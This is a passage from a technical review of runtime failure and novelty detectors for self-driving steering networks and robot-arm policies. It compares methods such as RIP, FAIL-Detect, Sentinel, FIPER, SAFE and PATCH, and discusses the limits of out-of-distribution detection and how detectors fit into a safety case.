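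ThirdEye's detection rate averaged 88% over the three warning times, below the 98% in its original study. Grewal and colleagues changed how they divided the recordings, because different computers had saved them at different frame rates, and they note that this changed the results of both older detectors. ThirdEye was most useful with faulty steering networks, where it caught 95% of failures on average while SelfOracle caught 57%. Attention maps should correct this weakness of SelfOracle. But fewer than half of ThirdEye's alarms were correct in the test with faulty networks, and only 12% were correct in mild weather.

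It was also slow, taking about 105 times as long per image as the ensembles, because it computes a new attention map for every frame. SelfOracle used the most memory, 27.6 GB, compared with 1.37 GB for all fifty networks of the large ensemble. That is surprisingly high for an autoencoder that compresses each image to two numbers, and it may be due more to the software than to the method.

Grewal and colleagues trained the networks in their ensembles on more than 32,000 sunny images and kept only those that could drive several laps without a mistake. Such networks should agree closely in sunshine, which makes later disagreement easier to notice. A manufacturer could train and select networks the same way, but the test does not show how an ensemble performs if some of its members are unreliable even in familiar conditions.

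It is also unclear what the reported precision, the share of alarms that were correct, would mean on the road. Grewal and colleagues say they measured false alarms on normal, sunny drives, but elsewhere they attribute the low precision to measuring it in abnormal conditions. If the false alarms came only from sunny drives, the figures exclude alarms in harmless rain, which would be common in everyday use. The study tested one steering network design in one simulator. It left automatic responses to the alarms, city driving and tests on physical vehicles for future work.

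### Planning with an ensemble

Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, used an ensemble to choose where the car should go as well as to raise an alarm. Their system, robust imitative planning (RIP), trains several networks on the same recordings of expert driving. Each network k estimates qₖ(y|x), the probability density that an expert facing the scene x would follow the path y. The disagreement about a path is

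u(y) = Varₖ[log qₖ(y|x)],

the variance across the networks, which serves as the novelty score.

A planner that uses only one network can choose a dangerous path because that network happens to rate it highly. The pessimistic version of RIP instead judges each path by its lowest rating and chooses

y* = argmax_y [minₖ log qₖ(y|x) + log p(G|y)],

where the last term rewards paths that end near the goal G. Another version replaces the minimum with the average. Suppose three paths lead equally close to the goal and the networks give them these values of log q:

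| Path | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Lowest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | −9 | −8 | −9 | −6 |
| B | −9 | −1 | −8 | −9 | −6 |
| C | −3 | −3 | −2 | −3 | −2.7 |

Network 1 alone would choose path A, and network 2 alone would choose B. Both versions of RIP choose C, which no network rates as unlikely. The variance is 12.7 for A and 0.2 for C. The car can therefore respond to an unfamiliar scene without stopping, as long as the networks agree on at least one good path.

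### Roundabouts, hills and unusual turns

Filos and colleagues created CARNOVEL, a set of 27 driving tasks in the CARLA simulator. The networks learned from a simulated autopilot in one town, then had to drive on hills, around roundabouts, through turns that were not right angles and in a busy town. The car used laser scans and always had its exact position. Each task had ten trials, and a trial succeeded only if the car reached its destination without an accident or a traffic violation.

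The table compares RIP with DIM, an earlier planner that uses a single network of the same kind. The optimistic ensemble scores each path by its highest rating instead of its lowest.

| Planner | Unusual turns | Busy town | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network (DIM) | 74.3% | 47.1% | 70.0% | 20.0% |
| Optimistic ensemble | 68.6% | 50.9% | 75.0% | 6.0% |
| RIP, average | 84.3% | 64.5% | 97.5% | 38.0% |
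| RIP, pessimistic | 87.1% | 62.7% | 87.5% | 42.0% |

On roundabouts, the optimistic ensemble succeeded in 6% of trials and the pessimistic one in 42%. The improvement came from avoiding paths that some of the networks rated as unlikely, rather than from the extra networks, which do not help much by themselves.

The evidence is strongest for hills and roundabouts. For unusual turns, the standard error of each RIP result is 14 percentage points, larger than the improvement over DIM. On these turns, the averaging version completed more trips than DIM but had about 40% more infractions per kilometre, a difference that is also uncertain. In the busy town, a planner that received the exact state of the simulation succeeded in 65.5% of trials, slightly more than either version of RIP. It failed every trial on roundabouts, so exact information about the surroundings does not compensate for a lack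 of relevant training.

Ordinary benchmarks can miss this kind of failure. Filos and colleagues report that two earlier methods, DIM and Learning by Cheating, solved nearly all of the standard CARLA challenge when trained in one town and tested in another. On the CARNOVEL roundabouts, they succeeded in only 20% and 8% of trials, respectively. The second town was new to both methods, but apparently not different enough from the first to reveal the problem.

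RIP also did better than DIM on real recordings from Boston and Singapore, where its planned paths ended about 9% closer to the human driver's final position. The researchers could not choose how to divide these recordings into training and test data, so they do not claim that the test scenes were out-of-distribution. The planners did not control a vehicle in this test.

Finding the best path takes a lot of computation. A version that chose from 64 fixed paths was about 20 times faster and did just as well in familiar scenes, but it was noticeably worse in unfamiliar ones, a weakness that testing only on familiar roads would miss. The fixed paths came from the training data, and an unusual bend may require a path that is not among them.

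### Asking for help before a crash

RIP can still choose a bad path when the networks agree on one or when no path is good. Filos and colleagues therefore tested whether the networks' disagreement could warn of a crash. For each planner, they collected 50 scenes that led to a crash and recorded the planner's uncertainty four seconds beforehand. RIP's variance was a useful warning, but DIM's score, the negative log-likelihood of its chosen path, was not. DIM evaluates the path with the same network that chose it, so a confident mistake can receive a good score. The paper shows this comparison as a graph and does not give a detection rate or a false alarm rate.

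In an adaptive version, AdaRIP, an expert supplies a path whenever u exceeds a threshold. The car follows that path, and the networks then learn from it. Filos and colleagues set the threshold on separate validation data to limit the share of missed failures rather than the share of false alarms. On the tasks where ordinary RIP did worst, the success rate rose with the number of expert demonstrations.

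This improvement comes both from the expert handling the immediate danger and from the networks learning what to do next time. In the experiments, the expert was CARLA's own autopilot, which needs no time to notice a request or understand the situation. A human driver would need more warning and might find frequent requests tiring. The networks may also need many demonstrations to learn a new manoeuvre, and they can forget older skills as they learn from new demonstrations. Filos and colleagues acknowledge both problems but do not solve them. Because of the forgetting, a car that has learned to handle a roundabout would need retesting on the roads it could already drive.

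## Novelty detection for learned robot arms

The ensemble methods for driving treat disagreement about the next action as a warning, because most stretches of road require one particular steering angle. A robot arm often has several equally good choices. If it has to stack three blocks in any order, six results are correct, and the demonstrations probably include several of them. Following the average of the demonstrated movements could send the arm into the empty space between two blocks, much as it could send a car between the two branches of a fork in the road.

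Many recent arms therefore use a generative policy, which learns the whole distribution of actions that people took and samples from it. The two common types, diffusion and flow matching, start from random noise and turn it into an action chunk, a short sequence of future movements. The arm carries out the first part of the chunk, and then the policy generates a new one. Two samples for the same camera image can differ greatly even when both would succeed.

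### Several valid actions for one scene

Variance is a poor measure of uncertainty for such a policy. Suppose an arm can pass an obstacle 10 cm to the left or 10 cm to the right, and ten sampled plans split evenly between the two. Their variance is 100 cm², although every plan works. In an unfamiliar scene, the ten plans might be spaced 1 cm apart, from 4.5 cm left to 4.5 cm right. The policy has no clear plan, but the variance is only 8.25 cm².

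*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* recommends entropy instead. With the positions sorted into bins 1 cm wide, the entropy is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of plans in bin i. This gives 0.69 for the first scene and 2.30 for the second, which ranks the two scenes correctly.

Failure also develops over a whole task. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), one policy failed at a simple task in several ways. The square piece slipped early in some runs and late in others, and sometimes it was left tilted on its peg. Researchers therefore usually label whole runs and count a run as flagged if it contains at least one alarm. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failed runs that are flagged and the share of successful runs that are not, so a detector that flags every run scores 50%.

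### Learning from successful runs alone

Xu and colleagues' system, FAIL-Detect, learns only from successful runs. It computes a score at each step and compares it with a conformal threshold that varies over the run. Of the nine scores they tried, five use only the robot's observations, two use only its planned actions, and two use both.

Their own score, logpZO, comes from a network f that learns to connect observations O with Gaussian noise Z. For every s between 0 and 1, training aims for

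f(O + s(Z − O), s) ≈ Z − O.

To score a new observation O, the detector takes one step, Ẑ = O + f(O, 0), and computes ‖Ẑ‖². Xu and colleagues expect a familiar observation to land among typical samples of the noise and an unfamiliar one to land farther from the origin.

This explanation does not quite fit a single step. At s = 0 the network receives O but no information about Z, so its best prediction is the average of Z − O, which is −O. A perfectly trained network would give Ẑ = 0 for every familiar observation. The score therefore works more like a prediction error, which rises when the network fails to produce −O. This makes it similar to random network distillation (RND), which trains one network to copy another with random weights.

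The researchers tested the scores on four simulated tasks (putting a square nut on a peg, moving a can, assembling a frame and passing a hammer between two arms) and two tasks on real arms (folding a towel and cleaning up a spill). To create unfamiliar conditions, they raised the simulated camera by 10 cm during a run, crumpled the towel and put a blue spatula beside it, or supplied a green cloth for the spill instead of a white or grey one. The table shows how often each score ranked first or in the top three, using two measures of accuracy in each setting.

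| Score | Simulation: first / top three, of 16 | Real arms: first / top three, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| logpZO | 9 or 10 / 11 | 7 / 9 |
| RND | 2 / 10 | 0 / 8 |
| Agreement between plans (STAC) | 4 / 9 | too slow to test |
| Distance to clusters of training images | 0 / 3 | 1 / 7 |

With the best score in each setting, balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real arms. An engineer has to choose a score in advance, and would probably get lower accuracy.

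In simulation, logpZO was among the three fastest scores in seven of eight settings. STAC usually raised its alarm only after a successful run would have ended, but much of that delay came from its constant threshold. On the nut task, where a successful run took 151 steps, a varying threshold moved STAC's average alarm from step 352 to step 119. It also raised STAC's accuracy in that setting but lowered it in some others.

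In tests on real arms, when the researchers calibrated thresholds only in familiar conditions, some scores flagged nearly every successful run in the changed conditions. Calibrating on successful runs from the new conditions helped, but an engineer would have to collect those runs first. The real tests also used only 12 to 23 runs to set the width of the threshold band, and several used fewer than the 19 runs needed for a conformal guarantee of 5%.

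### Checking whether successive plans agree

STAC is one half of Sentinel, a monitor that Christopher Agia and colleagues published in 2024. Agia's thesis, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, describes it in detail. Suppose a policy plans 16 steps and carries out eight before planning again. The old and new plans then overlap for eight steps. STAC samples many plans at both moments and measures the distance D between the two distributions over the shared steps. Its score is the running total,

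η = D₁ + D₂ + … + Dⱼ,

and the threshold is the 95th percentile of the totals from successful runs.

Comparing distributions allows for several valid actions. If half the samples go left and half go right at both moments, the distance is close to zero, even if one sampled plan goes left and the next goes right. However, the distribution also changes when a policy's samples are first split between left and right and then all go left. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* criticises STAC for treating such moments as uncertain when they are a normal part of the task.

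STAC catches erratic movement but can miss an arm that stalls or confidently puts an object in the wrong place, because the arm's plans still agree with each other. Sentinel's other half is a vision-language model that uses a video of the run so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit to judge whether the robot is making progress. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer, so this half is better suited to catching slow failures than imminent collisions. The model also needs video, since it classed every run as a failure in one test where it received a single image.

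The table gives detection and false alarm rates for two tasks. In the first, two simulated mobile robots closed boxes, some with unfamiliar dimensions. In the second, a real robot pushed a chair.

| Monitor | Closing a box: detected / false alarms | Pushing a chair: detected / false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| STAC | 99% / 6% | 80% / 10% |
| Vision-language model | 77% / 9% | 90% / 0% |
| Sentinel (either one) | 100% / 13% | 100% / 10% |

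These box failures were mostly erratic. In another simulated test, where failures mainly involved a lack of progress, STAC detected only 44% of them. Adding the vision-language model raised detection to 93% but also increased the false alarm rate by seven percentage points. The two detectors complement each other, but a system that raises an alarm whenever either one does also produces the false alarms of both.

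Relying on novelty alone also caused false alarms in the box task. The policy still succeeded in 41% of runs with unfamiliar boxes, but a detector that measured distance in the policy's own image features flagged all of those successful runs.

### Requiring both novelty and indecision

FIPER, the system in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, raises an alarm only when two scores are high together. One is RND applied to the policy's summary of its observations. The other is the entropy of the gripper positions across a batch of sampled plans, computed at each future step and summed. FIPER adds up each score over a short window of recent steps, because using only the latest step caused many more false alarms. Adding up scores over the whole run, as STAC does, made alarms come much later. Failed runs also tend to last longer, so a running total can exceed its threshold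 just because time has passed.

The researchers tested FIPER on three simulated and two real tasks, with changes such as blocks of a different size or a rope in a new starting position. The delay below is the average time from the start of a run to the alarm, as a share of the time limit.

| Rule and threshold | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either score, varying percentile | 100% | 95% | 2% |
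| Both scores, varying percentile | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Both scores, conformal band | 72% | 16% | 47% |

The researchers recommend the version in the second row. Its balanced accuracy was 78%, compared with 69% for logpZO and 68% for STAC in the same tests, but it ranged from 66% for sorting blocks to 96% for pushing a chair. The researchers set the thresholds for false alarm rates between 1% and 10%, but the actual rate was 35%. One reason is that the successful test runs included unfamiliar objects, while calibration used only familiar conditions. The varying percentile also lacks the conformal guarantee for a whole run. The researchers chose the window length and type of threshold that worked best across the test environments, so performance on a new task may well be lower.

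The rule can also miss errors when a policy confidently grasps the wrong part of an unfamiliar object. The policy produces similar plans each time, so its entropy can stay too low to trigger an alarm. Sentinel's vision-language model might catch this error once the task stops progressing.

### What labelled failures add

Novelty is a particularly awkward signal for a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which controls a robot from camera images and written instructions. People use these models partly because they can attempt new tasks, and every new task is novel. *SAFE* (2025) presents a detector that learns from both successes and failures instead. It takes the features from the VLA's last layer at each step, eₜ, and passes them through a small network g. One version adds up the results,

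sₜ = σ(g(e₁)) + … + σ(g(eₜ)),

where σ squeezes each value into the range from 0 to 1. Training raises this total for failed runs and lowers it for successful ones. A second version uses an LSTM, a network with a memory. People only need to label the outcome of each run, without marking when it began to go wrong.

The researchers tested SAFE with several VLA models and held some tasks out of the detector's training. The next table shows AUROCs averaged over four combinations of model and simulated benchmark.

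| Score | Learned from failures? | Seen tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE, adding version | Yes | 0.814 | 0.780 |
| SAFE, LSTM version | Yes | 0.823 | 0.770 |
| Nearest neighbours (cosine distance) | Yes | 0.813 | 0.739 |
| logpZO, adapted | Yes | 0.797 | 0.710 |
| RND, adapted | Yes | 0.746 | 0.660 |
| Variance of ten sampled actions | No | 0.713 | 0.708 |

This comparison does not show how much labelled failures help, because the researchers also gave failed runs to the older detectors to make it fairer. The nearest-neighbour score, for instance, is the distance to successful runs minus the distance to failed ones. SAFE's lead of about four percentage points over that score on unseen tasks therefore comes from using the same labels better. Its lead over the variance score, about ten points on seen tasks and seven on unseen ones, is closer to a comparison with and without labels,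 but variance measures indecision rather than novelty. A direct test would train logpZO once on successes alone and once on successes and failures.

The results suggest that failures have something in common across tasks. In *SAFE*, a plot of one VLA's features shows failed runs from different tasks moving into the same region. A detector trained on labelled examples can learn to recognise that region, while a novelty detector learns only that it lies outside the successful runs. Engineers can also use labels to limit missed failures, as Sinha and colleagues did for the taxiing aircraft.

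Collecting failures takes work and may damage equipment. For the tests on a real arm, the researchers recorded 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 tasks, or 780 runs. Collecting that many failures is manageable when the robot drops toys or misses grasps, but less so when it handles glass or works beside people. Some of SAFE's alarms also came only after the policy had frozen or an object had slipped from the gripper.

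### Watching the path of the planned movement

A detector can also ignore novelty that is irrelevant to the arm's next movement. PATCH, the obstacle detector by Zhou and colleagues, calculates where the planned actions will take the gripper and marks a corridor around that path in the camera image. It scores prediction errors only inside this corridor and raises an alarm only if they persist. It scores each small patch of the corridor separately, so an alarm also shows where the obstacle is.

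When a patch looks wrong, PATCH stores the predicted features in its memory instead of the observed ones, so an obstacle does not become familiar by staying in place. Sofman's off-road detector lacked this protection and stopped flagging a fence soon after the fence first appeared.

Zhou and colleagues also ran 20 trials per monitor in which an obstacle blocked a real arm or someone knocked over the rack it was using. The arm had to pause while another robot fixed the problem, then continue.

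| Monitor | Signalled correctly | Resumed correctly | Completed the task | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIPER-style score | 16 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 4 ms |
| Vision-language model | 17 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 2,850 ms |
| PATCH | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 18 ms |

The monitors detected the problem about equally well, but PATCH was better at detecting when it had gone, which matters for any fallback that pauses a task. The researchers adapted the FIPER-style monitor themselves, so its result does not directly test the original FIPER. PATCH needs fixed, carefully calibrated cameras. Its tests used staged disturbances and policies that succeeded in over 90% of undisturbed runs, so they provide little evidence of how well it detects errors that the policy makes by itself, such as a poor grasp.

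Zhou and colleagues report that Rewind-IL, another 2026 method based on action chunks, outperforms FIPER, but they did not include Rewind-IL in their own comparison.

### Comparing the systems

| Method | Data needed | Tasks | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAIL-Detect | Successful runs | Four simulated, two real | Balanced accuracy about 76% simulated, 74% real | Included in balanced accuracy | logpZO usually before a successful run would end |
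| Sentinel | Successful runs and a task description | Pushing a real chair | 100% | 10% | 9.6 s |
| FIPER | Successful runs | Three simulated, two real | 91% | 35% | 30% of the time limit |
| SAFE | Labelled successes and failures | Unseen simulated tasks | AUROC 0.78 | Depends on the threshold | Depends on the threshold |
| PATCH | Normal runs | Towel folding and cup placement, both real | 97% | 5% | 18 ms of computing per frame |

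These rows cannot be used to rank the methods. PATCH's rates are per short recording of a staged event, while Sentinel's and FIPER's are per whole run. Sentinel's 100% detection rate is based on ten failures, so the true rate could be about 70%. The delays for FAIL-Detect, Sentinel and FIPER are measured from the start of a run, so they do not show how quickly an alarm follows a mistake. PATCH's 18 ms excludes the time it spends waiting to see whether the evidence persists.

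The same score can perform differently in two studies. In Agia's test of pushing a T-shaped block, STAC had a balanced accuracy above 90%. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* uses data from that test but reports 71% for STAC, with a different window and an average over ten threshold settings. That gap is larger than the differences between most of the methods that paper compares.

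## How well novelty predicts failure

Hodge and colleagues point out that an unfamiliar scene can be safe. A controller can also fail in a familiar scene, so there are four possible cases, with the controller either failing or succeeding in each kind of scene.

| | The controller fails | The controller copes |
|---|---|---|
| Novel scene | On its first night drive, a car steers off an unlit road | Hot-air balloons fill the sky, and the car stays in its lane |
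| Familiar scene | On an ordinary sunny bend, the car follows the shadow of a fence instead of the lane marking | The car follows a straight, dry road by day |

A novelty alarm is useful on the unlit road but unnecessary under the balloons. A detector that compares images with the training data raises no alarm on the sunny bend, because hundreds of training images look similar.

### A perfect detector in an invented example

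Suppose a car meets 10,000 scenes, of which 200 are novel. The controller fails in 30% of the novel scenes and 1% of the familiar ones. (All these figures are invented.)

| | Fails | Copes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Familiar | 98 | 9,702 | 9,800 |
| Total | 158 | 9,842 | 10,000 |

A perfect novelty detector raises an alarm in all 200 novel scenes and in no others, so its AUROC for novelty is 1. But it catches only 60 of the 158 failures (38%), and 140 of its 200 alarms (70%) are needless. Its AUROC for failures is 0.68. A novel scene is 30 times as likely as a familiar one to end in failure, but most failures happen in familiar scenes because those are far more common.

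This detector already makes no mistakes about novelty, so these figures can improve only if the controller or its surroundings change. If retraining cut the failure rate in familiar scenes to 0.1%, the same detector would catch 86% of failures. If the failure rates stayed at their original levels but the car moved to a region where 2,000 of the 10,000 scenes were novel, it would catch 88%. In both cases, 70% of alarms would still be needless, because that share depends only on how often the controller handles novel scenes without failing.

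An alarm may be a sensible precaution even if no failure follows. Reacting to a 30% chance of failure is reasonable if the car loses only a few seconds, but less so if it stops in a busy lane each time.

### Judging a detector by the errors it catches

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that researchers should judge runtime monitors by how well they reject a network's errors. They define the scope of a network f as the set of inputs that it handles correctly,

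D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)},

where Ω(x) is the correct answer. Detecting inputs outside this set is out-of-model-scope (OMS) detection. Two networks with the same training data can make different mistakes, so each needs its own ideal OMS detector, while one ideal OOD detector would serve both. The distinction concerns how researchers test a detector, and they can test almost any novelty score either way.

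OMS also removes the need to decide what counts as OOD. When Guérin and colleagues made the photographs in CIFAR-10 progressively brighter, the network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then to 55.2% and 37.9%. It is unclear at which step the images become OOD, but anyone with the correct labels can check which ones the network got wrong.

For the main experiment, the researchers paired each of three familiar datasets with nine OOD sets. Three of these sets contained classes that the network had not learned, three contained familiar images that were brightened, blurred or pixelated, and three contained images altered to make the network fail. With two network designs, this gave 54 scenarios. They then simulated a perfect OOD detector by looking up which images were OOD.

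When the OOD images came from new classes, this detector caught a median of less than 93% of the network's errors, because it missed every error on familiar images. It did worse on the other OOD sets. The network had misclassified every new-class image that the detector rejected, since it can only choose from the classes it was trained on. On brightened, blurred and pixelated images, the detector also rejected many correct answers.

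The 93% depends on how many novel images the test contains, so it can't be compared directly with the 38% in the invented example. Suppose a network with 93.7% accuracy on familiar images is tested on 10,000 of them and 10,000 images from new classes. It gets 630 of the familiar images and all 10,000 of the others wrong, so a perfect OOD detector catches 94% of its errors. With only 200 images from new classes, the detector would catch 24%. A test set that is half novel therefore makes novelty detection look more useful than it would be on a car's usual route.

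### How the rankings changed

Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors across the 54 scenarios, both by how well they recognised OOD images and by how well they recognised errors. The two comparisons produced different patterns. Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the features of the training images and flags anything outside them, was clearly the most cautious monitor when judged by errors, with the highest detection rate, but did not stand out in this way when judged by OOD images. ReAct, which clips unusually high activations before computing a score, also showed its benefit most clearly when judged by errors.

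An engineer who chose a monitor based on an OOD benchmark could therefore choose the wrong one. The experiment doesn't show how much worse that monitor would perform in practice, because for each of the five monitors that need a threshold, the researchers used the threshold that best balanced precision and detection rate on the test. An engineer would have to choose a threshold without knowing the test results.

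They also questioned the usual practice of treating the whole training set as normal. One of their networks misclassified 127 of its own 50,000 training images. A novelty detector trained on all 50,000 learns to accept those 127 too, and they tend to be outliers that widen the range of images it accepts. Leaving out such images raised the average share of errors that Outside-the-Box caught from 75% to 77%, while its precision stayed at about 68%. The gain is small but statistically clear, and it requires no new data. Engineers could try the same with a steering network by leaving out frames where the network's steering angle differs greatly from the driver's.

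*Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) also judges a monitor by whether it rejects wrong predictions and accepts correct ones, wherever the input comes from. These studies mostly concern classifiers, whose answers are either right or wrong. A steering angle is rarely exactly right, so engineers must decide how much error to allow. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which applies the idea to aircraft that land using a camera, describes a model's scope as the inputs on which it is acceptably accurate.

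Even a fixed tolerance is a rough measure for a controller. A steering error of three degrees may be briefly harmless on an empty road but dangerous beside a lorry, and small errors can add up as the car drifts. Labelling scenes by what happens next is more reliable, as Stocco and Calzana did by counting crashes and departures from the road. By that standard, SelfOracle detected 76% of failures, but only about a third of its alarms were correct. FAIL-Detect's balanced accuracy on robot tasks was around 75%.

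### Where novelty and error rise together

Ranjbar and colleagues found that SegNet's loss generally rose with an image's novelty score. SegNet is a network that labels each pixel as road, car, pedestrian and so on. They trained it and their novelty detector, also a network, on the same 729 daytime images taken in clear weather, then tested both on daytime and night images.

The researchers plot this relationship but do not give a correlation coefficient. They report some scatter and suggest that SegNet may generalise better than the detector in some cases. Mixing day and night images limits what the plot can show. If night images are both more novel and harder to label, the points will slope upwards even if the score does not separate easy night images from hard ones. Pomerleau's drive from a one-lane road to a two-lane street had the same weakness.

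Novelty should predict failure best when a network is reliable on familiar images and generalises poorly to others. A network trained on only 729 images probably does generalise poorly. One trained on millions of varied images would cope with more unfamiliar scenes, so more of the alarms would be unnecessary. A larger share of its failures might also occur in scenes that resemble its training data, which a novelty detector would not flag.

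How well novelty predicts failure also depends on the type of novelty. Darkness is unfamiliar, and it is also harmful because it hides the lane markings and pedestrians that a driving system needs to see. Ranjbar and colleagues also trained their detector on a full collection of American driving images and examined the images it rated most novel. Some were blurred or discoloured, or showed road works, a crane or an obstructed view, all of which could plausibly cause trouble. Others just had cloud shapes that were rare in the collection.

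A version that scored parts of an image highlighted both a very dirty windscreen, which would matter to any camera behind it, and the reflection of a taxi's receipt printer. The score alone does not distinguish the two cases. Ranjbar and colleagues did not study how a car should change its driving in response to a score.

### What no detector can guarantee

Every detector accepts some inputs and flags the rest. Even if it flags 5% of familiar inputs, it could in principle flag no novel ones, because all the novel data could fall among the inputs it accepts. Collecting more familiar data does not remove this possibility.

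Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, proved that no method can guarantee better results than chance without some assumption about which novel distributions matter. Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, proved that in several general settings a detector cannot learn to approach the best possible performance as it gets more familiar data, but they also found conditions under which it can. The practical question is which of these conditions a robot's surroundings meet.

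Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, illustrate the need for assumptions with a single number x. Familiar values follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and novel values follow one with mean 2 and variance 1. The best way to separate them is to rank each value by the ratio

p(x | novel) / p(x | familiar).

A density model trained on familiar data supplies only the denominator. If the model fits that data exactly, its novelty score rises with distance from 0, so −2 and 2 get the same score. Li and colleagues point out that moving the model's mean away from the novel data can improve detection, even though the model then describes familiar values less accurately.

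The table gives the AUROC for a correct model and for one with its mean at −3. It also shows what happens if the novel values lie on the other side.

| Mean of the density model | Novel values around 2 | Novel values around −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (correct) | 0.855 | 0.855 |
| −3 (wrong) | 0.921 | 0.081 |

The wrong model does almost as well as possible in the first column because its error happens to suit the novel data, but it does far worse than chance in the second. An engineer cannot tell which model to prefer without knowing where novel values will appear.

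Detection could still work on the road despite these results, because a detector only has to handle the novelties that occur there, and engineers can anticipate how fog, snow and darkness change images. But someone can craft an input that the detector classifies as familiar and that still makes the controller fail.

### The wrong question

Li and colleagues object more broadly to detectors that use a classifier trained only on familiar classes. They argue that such detectors measure something other than whether an input comes from the training distribution.

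A feature-based detector measures how far an input's features are from those of the training images. A classifier learns features that separate its own classes, but these features may not separate those classes from other inputs. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which did not require it to learn what distinguishes a cat from a dog. When they used the Mahalanobis distance in the network's features to detect dogs, the AUROC was 0.537, barely above chance.

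One study tested how well any distance formula could separate novel images from familiar ones by training a linear classifier on the features of both. Even with novel images to train on, which a detector would not normally have, the classifier could not fully separate difficult novel images from familiar ones. Using novel images to choose the most useful directions in the feature space improved detection with the Mahalanobis score by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the directions that worked best for one set of novel images made detection worse on others.

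An uncertainty-based detector measures a classifier's uncertainty about which label to choose. That uncertainty can be high for a familiar photograph that shows two objects and low for a novel image. Across 14 models, detectors of this kind missed more than 60% of novel images on average when the threshold accepted 95% of familiar ones.

This objection to uncertainty scores matters less when a detector is meant to predict failure. In Li and colleagues' tests, a familiar photograph with two possible labels counts against an uncertainty score because the image is not novel. A familiar fork in the road is also ambiguous, but an alarm there could be useful if the network is about to steer between the two branches. For a car, uncertainty about the right action may matter more than novelty. Confident mistakes remain a problem whether the detector is judged on finding novelty or on predicting failure.

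Li and colleagues extend the objection to ensembles. As the familiar data grow, the networks' weights become more certain and the networks disagree less, although novel inputs still exist. With unlimited data, the disagreement would vanish. In an experiment with three classes, detection got worse as they added training data. They modelled uncertainty only in the last layer of one network, so the experiment is indirect evidence about ensembles of separately trained networks. Grewal and colleagues got good results from such ensembles in simulated driving, where they counted failures instead of novel images, but their results do not show what would happen with far more training data.

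### Outlier data and narrower definitions

If detection needs an assumption about novelty, one reply is to supply it as data. In outlier exposure, engineers add a set of unrelated images and train the classifier to be uncertain about them. The loss is

L = E_in[ℓ(f(x), y)] + α E_out[ℓ(f(x′), u)],

where ℓ is the usual classification loss, x′ is an outlier, u gives every class the same probability and α sets the weight of the second term.

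Li and colleagues found that training a network on outliers helped it detect most of the new classes in their tests, but not handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers. The training also made the network less accurate on familiar images, and on images with changed conditions accuracy fell by more than 10%. A car trained this way might be better at recognising snow as unusual but worse at driving in it. If the controller and the detector are separate networks, engineers can use outliers to train only the detector, which avoids this loss of accuracy in the controller.

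Another option is to add an "anything else" class. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. It correctly assigned bottles and cans to the extra class but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are more similar to porcupines. The method works when the examples of "anything else" resemble the unfamiliar inputs the system will meet later. Li and colleagues say such examples are hard to provide in autonomous driving because the unfamiliar inputs are different each time.

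Another response is to narrow the definition of novelty. Hodge and colleagues favour task-aware detectors, which react to unfamiliar features only if they matter to the robot's task. OMS detection drops novelty as a criterion altogether. Both approaches require an engineer to know something about the task or the controller's errors, which makes the detector less independent of the system it monitors.

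Testing a monitor by the errors it catches still requires varied test data. If every test drive takes place in sunshine, a monitor may catch every error in the tests and still miss errors in fog. Guérin and colleagues therefore recommend including OOD images in OMS tests, which researchers rarely do.

Li and colleagues also question whether detection should be the aim when the change is mild. A network that classifies noisy images correctly is more useful than one that flags them. Engineers often train networks to produce the same output despite such changes, which makes the changes harder to detect from the outputs. For a driving system, it may be sensible to train the controller to handle light rain and keep the alarm for conditions it still cannot handle.

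### Three regions in the safety case

A safety case uses a chain of arguments to link a claim, such as "the vehicle is acceptably safe in its operational design domain", to documented evidence. Engineers start from the hazards of the whole system and work out what each component, including the learned one, must do to control them. They must get the case approved before the vehicle enters service and keep it up to date afterwards. A novelty detector can support the case only for the hazards it can reveal.

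Hodge and colleagues distinguish three regions where the assumptions behind a learned model can break down.

| Region | Driving example | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the ODD | A car approved only for dry roads meets snow | A sensor, map or clock that checks the written limits; a novelty detector if the images look different |
| Inside the ODD, but not covered by the data | The ODD includes tunnels, but the recordings contain almost none | A novelty detector |
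| Covered by the data, but badly learned | The recordings contain many sharp bends, but the network still cuts the corner | Tests with known correct answers; sometimes a score taken from the controller |

A detector is most useful in the middle row, because no written rule describes what the recordings lack. In the first row, it is a backup for simpler checks. It may miss a car leaving its approved district if the next district looks the same. It may also accept conditions outside the ODD if some of them were in the training data, which is why Hodge and colleagues want engineers to check the data for relevance.

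A detector that uses only images cannot detect the cases in the last row, although Hodge and colleagues count this region as OOD for the model. In the invented example, all 98 failures on familiar inputs would happen even with a perfect novelty detector and a perfect fallback.

Hodge and colleagues note that a separate detector can be designed to recognise familiar inputs that the model gets wrong. A detector built into the model takes less computing power, but its performance depends on the model it monitors. This matters to the safety case because a fault in the layers they share could both cause a bad steering command and prevent the alarm.

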